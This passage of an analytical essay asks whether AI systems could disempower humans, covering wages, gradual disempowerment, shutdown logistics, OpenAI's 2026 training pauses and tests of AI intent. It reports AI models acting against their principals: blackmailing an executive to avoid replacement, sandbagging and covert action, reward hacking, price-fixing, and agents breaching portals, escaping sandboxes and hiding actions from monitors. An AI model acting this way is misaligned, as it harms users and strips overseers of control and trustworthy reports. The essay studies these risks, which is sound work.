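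Whether people could live on ten cents an hour would depend on what ten cents could buy. If AI labour made everything cheaply, prices would fall along with wages. Restrepo shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much in real terms as before AGI, provided that computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI and go on producing what they used to produce.

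But that zone would also need land and energy, and AI companies might have bid up their prices. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument would then fail, although he expects AI to help expand the supply of both. Barnett considers such fixed resources the main long-run threat to wages. Suppose that landowners receive a tenth of all income in a standard economic model, and AI multiplies both labour and capital by 100 while the amount of land stays the same. Wages then fall to 100^(−0.1), or 63 per cent, of their earlier level. Better technology could cancel this fall if it raised productivity by 58 per cent, so wages might well rise for years first. Barnett expects them to fall eventually, because innovation has physical limits. He guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance within a century.

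Smith shares the worry about land and energy. Horses never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things, but after cars arrived, people found more profitable uses for the city land and human effort that horses required. When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he added that the real economic danger was AI taking too much land and energy, and he called for laws to limit data centres' use of both.

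### When the ceiling fails

Scarce computing power raises the ceiling on human wages. If a shortage of chip factories or legal limits on data centres keep AI labour at $100 an hour, a person with an h of 0.2 can earn up to $20 an hour. Smith notes that the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years, which suggests that chips may stay scarce even if energy is plentiful. The ceiling would fall as suppliers caught up with demand.

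The ceiling on pay also rises for work that AI does badly. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* is named for the observation that seeing and handling objects, which people find easy, often takes far more computing than mathematics does. If essential physical tasks need enough computing, people could keep doing them for a long time and keep a share of the growing income. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* also expects pay to rise for tasks that are hard to automate, but warns that a single breakthrough could erase the increase.

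Other tasks may stay with people because the law requires a human judge or because customers want a human performer. The formula doesn't apply when the buyer won't accept a machine at any price. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* gives professional sport, entertainment and companionship as examples, but points out that nothing guarantees that there will be enough of these jobs for everyone who wants one, or that they will pay well. Similarly, people still keep horses for pleasure, but far fewer than they once kept for work.

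Income from ownership doesn't raise the ceiling on wages, but people with other income don't have to live on their wages. Barnett stresses that his forecast covers wages, not welfare, because dividends, government payments or charity could still support people comfortably. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. Without a policy like these, ownership would protect relatively few people. The richest tenth of American households own about nine tenths of the country's privately held shares, and billions of people elsewhere own none.

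### Automation without workers' savings

Workers also help to pay for automation, because their savings fund some of the investment. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could continue without that money. They call this point automation breakaway, and they define it with a surplus,

B = (savings from capital income) + (savings from artificial-labour income) − (investment needed to continue automating).

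Artificial labour means AI and robots that do workers' jobs but that investors can own and multiply. Breakaway occurs when B is above zero.

In an invented example, an economy produces 100 units of income a year, of which owners of capital receive 35, owners of artificial labour 5 and workers 60. The owners save 30 per cent of their income, or 12 units, but further automation costs 20, so it still depends on financing from workers. Later, capital earns 33, artificial labour 37 and workers 25. Total income has fallen to 95, but the owners now save 21, which is enough to finance automation themselves. Edhan and Hellman prove more generally that automation can become financially independent of workers even while it lowers output, because it moves income to the owners, who finance it.

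In the model, a job survives while at least one of its core tasks still needs a person, so the model doesn't predict that everyone will lose their job. If AI can do 90 per cent of tasks and a job has ten independent core tasks, the chance that AI can do them all is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. Average pay in the surviving jobs could rise while workers' total income fell.

Breakaway would remove one source of workers' influence, their ability to slow automation by withholding their savings. It would not make AI systems independent of humans, because in this model people still own the capital and the artificial labour. The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how close any real economy is to breakaway.

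### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of the economy without any AI system intending it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They consider these institutions' dependence on people a less visible but more important reason. Workers have received about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the country's output.

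In their account, competition gradually removes this dependence. A company that requires a human decision at every step loses customers to one that lets AI decide. As wages shrink, consumers have less to spend, so businesses produce less for them. Governments then collect more tax from AI profits and less from workers, so they have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that can ignore the public because they live on oil revenue. Automated police forces and armies would remove another check on governments, because human police and soldiers can refuse orders. AI companies could also use their profits to lobby for rules that speed up the process.

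The result could be relative disempowerment, in which people live well but make few of the decisions that matter, or absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford food or electricity while the economy grows fast. Kulveit and colleagues believe disempowerment could become permanent and might lead to extinction, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

Each step has an ordinary motive, such as cutting costs or keeping up with a rival country, so a low estimate of P(intent) is little reason to think this outcome is unlikely. Without intent, AI systems doing their jobs for rival companies would undercut one another, and a government that wanted to reverse the trend would face lobbyists but no AI system secretly working against it. A system with intent could run at a loss to buy up a supplier that everyone depended on. Its copies in different companies could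 secretly cooperate, and it could fight any law that threatened its position. But it would have to find the money for all this, which is difficult when competition keeps prices close to costs.

### Politics, redistribution and ownership

Smith doubts that governments would let people starve so that data centres could grow. They could cap AI's use of energy or tax its owners, and voters would have strong reasons to demand both. But governments have often acted too late or not at all. Smith mentions a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s, which cash crops may have worsened. India was then under British rule and its people had no vote, so the example is less worrying for democracies than for places where people already have little power.

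Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state. People who live on government payments depend on the government, which no longer depends on their taxes. Norway is some evidence that this need not end badly. It has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s, put much of the money in a public fund, and remained a democracy. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes, so it is better evidence of the value of strong institutions than of what happens when a state no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes.

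Human ownership of AI is a more direct protection, since the profits would go to people even if they earned little from work. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's objection that owners can lose power when technology changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy, for example, began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost ground to entrepreneurs. This is a fair warning about relative influence, but the aristocrats lost power to other humans, and many of them stayed rich for generations.

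*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that such problems could arise but guesses that they are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also asks why people couldn't respond to them as they emerged, and argues that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI reliably served human interests. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* also thought the process was more likely to concentrate power in a few people, or in plainly misaligned AI systems, than to disempower everyone.

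These criticisms are persuasive about the early stages, when people still have votes, wages and the ability to strike. They are weaker about later stages, because the process would gradually remove these means of responding. If a few owners kept control of the AI systems, most people would have lost their influence to those owners. The AI systems would have outcompeted humans only if the owners could no longer overrule them either.

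### AI systems running small businesses

Experiments with real money suggest that making a steady profit, the first step toward outcompeting people through markets, has been hard for AI systems. In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and did not take up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that it could have bought for $15.

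With newer models and better tools for tracking costs, the shop was making money most weeks by the end of 2025. The AI agents were still easy to fool. They were ready to agree to a contract for future onion deliveries until an employee pointed out that US law bans trading in onion futures. In a similar trial at the Wall Street Journal, reporters talked the model into giving its stock away, and the business ended up more than $1,000 in the red.

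Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench 2, in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. In February 2026 the company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, a record at the time. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. The model promised refunds that it never paid, and in a version with competing machines it arranged to fix prices with its competitors.

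Developers have released several stronger models since then, so these results probably understate what AI can now do. Even so, the shops failed mainly because customers could talk the model into bad deals, and a system trying to accumulate wealth would attract swindlers far more determined than office staff. None of the trials tested whether AI could expand a business, employ a large workforce or compete with an established company.

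### Employment so far

The clearest sign of displacement is among young workers. Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Their first study, in 2025, found a relative decline of 13 per cent. The most exposed jobs include software development and customer service, where AI can do many of the tasks that companies used to give to beginners.

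The same update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". Overall employment can remain stable despite a gap between two groups of young workers, especially if experienced staff keep their jobs. AI may not explain the whole gap, since technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found in 2025 that chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours among 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations, ruling out average effects larger than 1 per cent. But their data ended in 2024, before AI agents could do much work on their own.

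Pay would be a better test of the wage ceiling than employment. If AI labour were already setting the price of a job, the wages of people still doing it would fall towards the cost of computing. The first Stanford study found that companies had mostly adjusted by employing fewer young people and had changed pay little.

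## Could people refuse to connect such a system, or shut it down?

An AI system would fail to outcompete humans, whether it used force or trade, if people kept it away from the machines it needed or stopped it in time. Many people expect that nobody would give one system that much access, that somebody would switch it off once it misbehaved, or that other AI systems and human institutions would protect people. If even one of these expectations is reliable, the system will fail however good its plans are.

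### Would anyone grant that much access?

No single person has to decide to connect an AI system to the world. A bank gives an AI agent access to its payments, a hospital gives one access to its stock records, and a manufacturer lets one schedule its robots, each for its own reasons. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40 per cent of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent, which suggests that many firms give AI more to do before they have proof that it pays. Adoption is much lower across all US firms. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports that 22 per cent said they used AI in response to a Census question, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier.

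A few developers supply most of the leading models, so each developer's models can have access at many companies. If 200 of the 500 largest companies used agents and three developers shared the business equally, each developer's models would have some access at about 67 of them. But copies at different companies have separate permissions, so they would form one system with broad access only if they could act together.

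Owners can require a person to approve every important action, but if an agent asks for 200 approvals a day and each takes a minute, somebody spends more than three hours a day on them. A competitor that drops the approvals saves those hours. Owners are much less tempted to drop them where a mistake would be disastrous and the saving small. Few people are employed to launch nuclear missiles, so automating their jobs would save almost nothing. It is therefore most plausible that people would refuse to connect an AI system to nuclear weapons, and least plausible that they would refuse to connect one to offices, warehouses and payments.

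A refusal also has to hold when the system tries to get around it. On 18 June 2026, a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, denied some information to an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicines. The agent got in anyway and reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The portal was an old system that held no sensitive data, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor.

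The delay in discovering and reporting the breach was more worrying than the damage. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, and told the Australian government 30 days later, on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report. Australia's own systems had not detected it either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why, as reported in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

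In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations since April, during cybersecurity tests that people had set up wrongly. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Meta has disclosed similar cases, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own cyber tests, most of them by Mythos 5. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities.

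The models in these tests were supposed to practise hacking, but they went beyond the intended targets. The Medicare agent is clearer evidence that refusal isn't enough, because it had an ordinary research task and the portal had rejected its request. Still, none of these cases gave an agent lasting control of anything physical. They show that an owner's refusal doesn't protect a badly defended computer, but they fall far short of showing that it wouldn't protect a power station.

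### What a shutdown needs

Switching off a model that runs on known computers is easy, and Sienicki and Sienicki accept that it is often an effective safeguard. To use it, people have to detect that something is wrong, somebody has to have the authority to act, that person needs the physical means to stop every part of the system that matters, and the cost of stopping has to be tolerable. They also have to do all this quickly enough:

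time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is done.

An incident on 20 September 2026 gives real values for the left-hand side. During a training run, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot. According to Mediafax, OpenAI's monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes, and a human reviewer began looking at it three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have been stopped. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

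At 50 tokens per second, one agent could write about half a million tokens in that time, enough for several novels. Most of the delay came after detection. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, at least for its most serious alerts. If the September alert was one of these, the response took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

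False alarms help explain why people hesitate. Suppose a company's agents take ten million actions a day, its monitor wrongly flags one action in 100,000, and a real violation happens once a week. Staff would see 700 false alarms for every real violation. Automatic limits avoid this hesitation because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, they can act before anyone understands the problem. But each false alarm then interrupts legitimate work.

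The authority to shut down a model is clearest when its developer runs it on its own computers, and less clear when a customer in another country runs it or the developer doesn't want to stop. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Such a law would help provide the physical means to stop a model but would not specify when to use them. Political willingness can't be assumed either, since President Trump said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

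Physically shutting down a system is harder when it runs at many sites. Suppose copies run at 20 sites, and people have a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping all 20 is only 36 per cent. A second attempt at any site still running raises it to 95 per cent, provided that the system hasn't started copies elsewhere in the meantime. People can therefore take more than one attempt to stop every copy, but they have to act faster than the system can spread.

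Large models can't spread instantly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours, about as long as OpenAI took to stop its run in September. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, the transfer would take more than nine days. The copy would also need a server with many expensive chips, so it couldn't run on a phone. But stopping every copy would not undo what the system had already done, such as making payments, and people might still be following its instructions.

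Dependence raises the cost of stopping. Let p be the chance that an alarm is genuine, L the loss if it is genuine and nobody acts, and D the cost of the shutdown. On a simple calculation, people should switch the system off if

p × L > D.

Suppose a system runs a bank's payments, and shutting it down would cost $100 million. If an alarm has a 1 per cent chance of being genuine, and ignoring a genuine one would cost $1 billion, the expected loss from ignoring it is $10 million, so the bank leaves the system running. If a working backup cut the cost of a shutdown to $5 million, the bank would switch the system off. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend independent fallbacks and staff who still know how to do the work. Without these, an organisation may have the legal right to stop a system but be unable to do so in practice. The bank's calculation is also too narrow, because it counts only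 the bank's own losses and the harm may fall on everyone.

Yampolskiy (2020) is more pessimistic in *On Controllability of AI*, describing shut-off mechanisms and other limits on what a system can do as temporary measures at best. But he deliberately analyses the hardest case, a superintelligence that improves itself recursively. Although a method that works on such a system should also work on weaker ones, a method that fails on it may still work on a system about as capable as skilled people.

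### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has stopped important work twice. In July 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, it halted research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's announcement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's new monitoring alone uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

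The pause was only partial, as smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August, then restarted it under new security requirements, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It had also slowed work on its new model, Astra, because of what the model might be able to do in cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading AI company had made such a commitment for that reason before.

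The second pause followed the incident of 20 September. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since it improved its security in August, and concludes that the improvements were insufficient. The company resumed training on 1 October, after what it counted as an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

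During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses and found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. Two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed an earlier period and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the groups it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

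These pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop expensive work when it wants to, even with competitors close behind. Anthropic did not pause at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic said in August that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that pauses alone therefore risks losing customers and investors to one that doesn't.

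The pauses are much weaker evidence about whether people could stop a system that resisted on a large scale. OpenAI controlled the computers, had undisputed authority over them, and could leave its customers' services running. Some models have resisted shutdown in laboratory experiments, but OpenAI reported no attempt by its models to prevent either pause. A system that intended to outcompete people would have reason to wait until copies were running elsewhere, or until so many businesses depended on it that stopping it would cause serious disruption.

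### Would other AI systems defend people?

OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Its monitors already use automated detectors that examine a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. The monitors caught the September escape within minutes, but Mediafax reports that OpenAI later found similar cases, not all of which had been flagged as seriously as they should have been.

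If many companies and governments have capable AI systems, a system that tries to seize power will face others that are just as capable. Karnofsky considers this objection in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He thinks it is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about new military technology, but not to one in which AI systems collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to work together against them. In that case, the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of humans, even if the systems came from rival companies.

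Whether AI systems would conspire with each other depends partly on how similar they are. Suppose 1,000 AI systems are in a conspiracy and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is about 0.7 per cent. If they are copies of the same model and all decide the same way, that chance is 99.5 per cent. A conspiracy among models from different developers, trained in different ways, should therefore be much harder to keep secret than one among a million copies of the same model.

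Conspiring AI systems would also find it easier to cooperate if they could communicate privately and verify one another's promises. Without that verification, weaker systems might fear that the strongest would discard them after winning. Developers can make cooperation less likely by isolating agents from one another and training models to report misconduct, though a model that behaves well in training may not do so when the stakes are higher.

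AI agents can cooperate without permission. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI agents built their own message board, according to Axios, and those that tested its defences in September also found ways to communicate across the barriers between them. In the vending-machine simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices with its competitors. But these cases don't show that systems from rival developers would take risks for one another to take power from people.

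A balance of power also protects people only if some of the powerful systems act in their interest. Two AI systems could keep each other in check for decades while both took land and electricity from humans. The balance-of-power objection is convincing if most capable systems do what their owners want, but it fails if they all go wrong in the same way, for example because every developer uses similar training methods.

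Governments might intervene if a developer lost control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any state racing to dominate through AI threatens the others, whether it keeps control of its system or loses it. Rivals would therefore have reason to sabotage the project through covert cyberattacks or, in extreme cases, strikes on data centres. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and claims that the leading AI powers are already in it.

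If a developer can't or won't stop its system, a rival government could sabotage it. Sabotage works best against a large project in a few known buildings, before the system has spread. The rival also has to notice the danger, and bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear warnings, greater openness about data centres, and building them far from cities, which would make such a strike less dangerous. Neither sabotage nor these measures would help much against AI systems that were already running the economies and armies of both countries.

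### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, combined several of these objections in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the world about as much as electricity did, but over decades and under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor start with diffusion, the process by which people adopt a technology and reorganise their work around it. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital has to test it, train staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, though it helped with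 only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. On this view, people have time to notice problems and withdraw access.

Their second point is that capability is different from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People can limit an AI system's power even when they can't limit its capability, by auditing it, monitoring it, giving it only the permissions its task requires, and installing circuit breakers like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of this kind of control. They also doubt that anyone would put a system in charge of something important, such as a power grid, before it had proved reliable in less important work, and a system that misunderstood simple instructions would fail at that work.

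Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because a failure at one of them would then affect everyone. Their approach fits the balance-of-power objection well, since many different systems and defenders are harder to defeat than one. It does less to stop several developers from making the same mistake.

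Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in July 2025 with "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology". They argue that AI is already spreading quickly because individuals start using it at work without waiting for their institutions. They also doubt that human control would be enough if systems much more capable than people had the wrong goals. They add that AI companies can use their own models for research straight away, so the most important changes might happen before the rest of the economy has adopted much AI.

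McKinsey's figures partly support both sides. If the share of large companies scaling up agents kept rising by 13 percentage points a year, it would reach 100 per cent in less than five years, compared with the forty that electric motors took. But a company can scale up agents without reorganising itself around them, and the share reporting an effect on profit has not changed, which suggests that reorganisation is slow. The Medicare case counts against the argument from diffusion, because the portal's operators had never adopted the agent that entered it. It fits the argument from resilience better, since the breach did little harm and the responsible minister then asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected system.

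The expectation that a system will have to prove itself first has a more serious weakness. A record of reliable work shows that a system is competent and has behaved well with the access it had, but a system that behaved well in order to get more access would have the same record. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can test for. That is reasonable for systems that can't tell when they are being tested, but much less reassuring for those that can.

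In November 2025, members of both camps looked for common ground in a joint article in Asterisk. They agreed that nobody has solved the problem of giving AI systems goals that reliably match people's, and that an AI system that could do everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that, for now, AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical infrastructure. McKinsey's survey figures don't show how many of the AI agents now used in large companies already do either of these things.

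## What would count as intent, and do current systems show it?

Ricón could give his imagined AI system a harmful goal, but nobody can reliably read a real system's goals from its internal numbers. Researchers have to infer them from what the system does, which requires a test that some systems would fail.

### A test of intent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was built to do, as we do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires and predict that it will do what is rational given them. Hardly anyone could predict a chess program's next move from its code, but any chess player can predict that it will probably save a threatened queen. Dennett thought that a system whose behaviour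 we can reliably predict in this way really does have beliefs. Whether he was right hardly matters for safety, because a program that plays as if it wanted to win will beat us whether or not it really wants to.

The intentional stance is too generous to serve as a test by itself. It works even on a thermostat, which acts as if it wanted the room at 20 degrees but has nothing else to try if the boiler breaks. A stricter working test says that an AI system intends an outcome if it

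- chooses an action because it expects the action to bring about that outcome,
- switches to other means when something blocks the first, and
- does this across different settings, not just in one conversation or experiment.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues give the word "because" an exact meaning in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would remove its reason for acting as it did. Let U measure how well things turn out by the agent's objective, let a be the action it chose, and let b be an alternative that would otherwise have been worse. The agent intends the outcome if, for some such b,

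E[U | b, outcome guaranteed] ≥ E[U | a].

Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent gains 10 points if surgical gloves arrive and loses 1 point for placing an order. Ordering is worth 9 points and doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent orders. If the gloves were certain to arrive anyway, doing nothing would be worth 10 and the agent wouldn't order, so it intends the gloves to arrive. The delivery lorry also wakes the neighbours. If something else were certain to wake them, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and the agent would still order, so it doesn't intend to wake them.

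If the agent also tries a second supplier when the first has run out, and behaves the same way at other hospitals, it passes the whole test. A chatbot does not pass by writing a speech for a film villain who plans to enslave humanity. The speech mentions that outcome, but the chatbot doesn't choose its words to bring it about, and it will write a gardening column next if asked.

Small changes in the definition of intent can change which outcomes count as intended. *The Reasons that Agents Act* points out that an earlier definition, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, could count an agent as intending things it couldn't influence. It could also miss the outcome that was the agent's reason for acting.

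The test also separates intent from harm. A system that drains a river to cool its generators intends to get the water, but it doesn't intend the drought downstream, because it would keep pumping even if the drought were going to happen anyway. It could ruin the people who live there without intending to hurt them. This would still satisfy the argument's fourth premise, which requires only that the system takes what people need as a means to something else.

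### Where a harmful goal could come from

The simplest source of intent is a person's instruction. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons, posted about its plans on Twitter and achieved nothing. The agent did what its user asked, so this was not a failure of alignment, meaning the match between a system's goals and those of the people who build or use it. A more capable, equally obedient system would have been more dangerous.

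A person can also supply the strategy and use the AI system only to carry out each step. The intent is then the person's, just as the intent behind Stuxnet was its makers', since Stuxnet had no goals of its own. This kind of misuse could come sooner than an AI system with its own plans, because it requires a less capable system. But one person can direct only a limited number of operations at once, and the messages between people and the system are evidence that investigators could find. If the person states the goal once and leaves the rest to the system, the system itself can meet the test of intent.

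The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in an essay that people who find rogue AI implausible wrongly dismiss the whole danger, because the basic problem is the power that superhuman AI would give to anyone who had it. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking such a system to design and release a deadly virus. A real cult, Aum Shinrikyo in Japan, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them scientists, and its leaders had moved from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. They killed dozens of people with sarin and other weapons. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests offers limited protection, because people who have their own copy can retrain it. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that for a few hundred dollars he could make an existing open model far more helpful with dangerous biology.

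Nielsen assumes a superhuman system, so his example doesn't show what a system as capable as skilled people could do for a cult. Such a system would depend on access, and a small cult has little to give it. A government that has already connected AI systems to its army and power grid is a more worrying source of instructions. But if the person who gave the order stayed in charge, people would have lost to that person, not to the AI system.

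A badly specified objective can produce a harmful goal that nobody asked for, as Russell warned. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes an agent that had to recreate a software library during training. The agent could test the library but was not supposed to see its code. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original code, copied it, and received a reward, because the reward depended only on the result.

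Training can also teach the wrong goal when the reward is correct. In an experiment published in 2022, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin during training.

Finally, a system can acquire an instrumental goal while working towards something harmless. An agent that needs a locked file may start looking for passwords. Instrumental convergence is the claim that a few such goals, like gaining resources, help with almost any task.

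These sources of intent call for different precautions. Checking who uses a system helps against malicious instructions but not against a goal the system learned in training. Better training rewards won't stop a cultist from instructing the system to cause harm.

### Experiments on blackmail and scheming

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of "agentic misalignment" in 16 leading models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, a model managed the email of an invented company and had instructions to promote American industry. It learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it with a model that had different goals, and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement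 and the conflict of goals, the blackmail almost disappeared, so the models were responding to their situation and not just to the compromising emails.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on a study of scheming published in September 2025. A model schemes when it pretends to go along with people while secretly pursuing something else. The researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately hid or distorted information that mattered to its task. In one test, a model read that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it did too well in chemistry, and sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. Across 26 evaluations, OpenAI's o3 acted covertly 13 per cent of the time and o4-mini 8.7 per cent.

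The researchers then trained both models to reason about written principles against deception before acting. The rates of covert action fell to 0.4 and 0.3 per cent, about a thirtieth of what they had been. But the models' reasoning also mentioned more often that they might be being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in situations that don't look like tests.

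Critics say that such scenarios encourage the behaviour they are meant to test for. Anthropic's story combines an affair, a deadline and a threat, as a thriller might, and leaves the model few other ways to protect its goal. A model trained on human fiction might simply continue the plot. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes to use language. The ape researchers had relied too much on striking anecdotes, used too few controls and too readily seen human traits in their subjects.

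One of Anthropic's own results complicates this criticism. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was in a test. If it had been playing a part in an obvious story, it should have resorted to blackmail at least as often when it recognised the story. However, a model's statements about its beliefs may be unreliable. The experiment also didn't measure how often such situations arise in ordinary use, so the critics are right that 96 per cent is not an estimate of P(intent).

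Newer work raises doubts about whether models have stable goals. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options from five models. They asked the same questions both alone and as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. When the models compared 50 possible outcomes, the broad order of their preferences held across these tasks, but the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a factor of 2.47 at the median. Choices about harm and self-preservation were among those that depended most on the task.

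This counts against treating one experiment as proof of a fixed goal. But Trhlik and colleagues studied the choices models make in writing rather than in action, and a script written in a user's voice may reasonably express the user's values. A dangerous preference that appears only in some settings is also still a concern if a company runs the model in thousands of settings.

According to The Decoder, by summer 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents acted against their users' wishes, escaped from tests or made up results. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an automated summary of METR's May 2026 report, lists both deception and unauthorised actions in 25 of the 44. It also says that no company had found clear evidence of long-term power-seeking in its deployed models.

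### The Hugging Face incident

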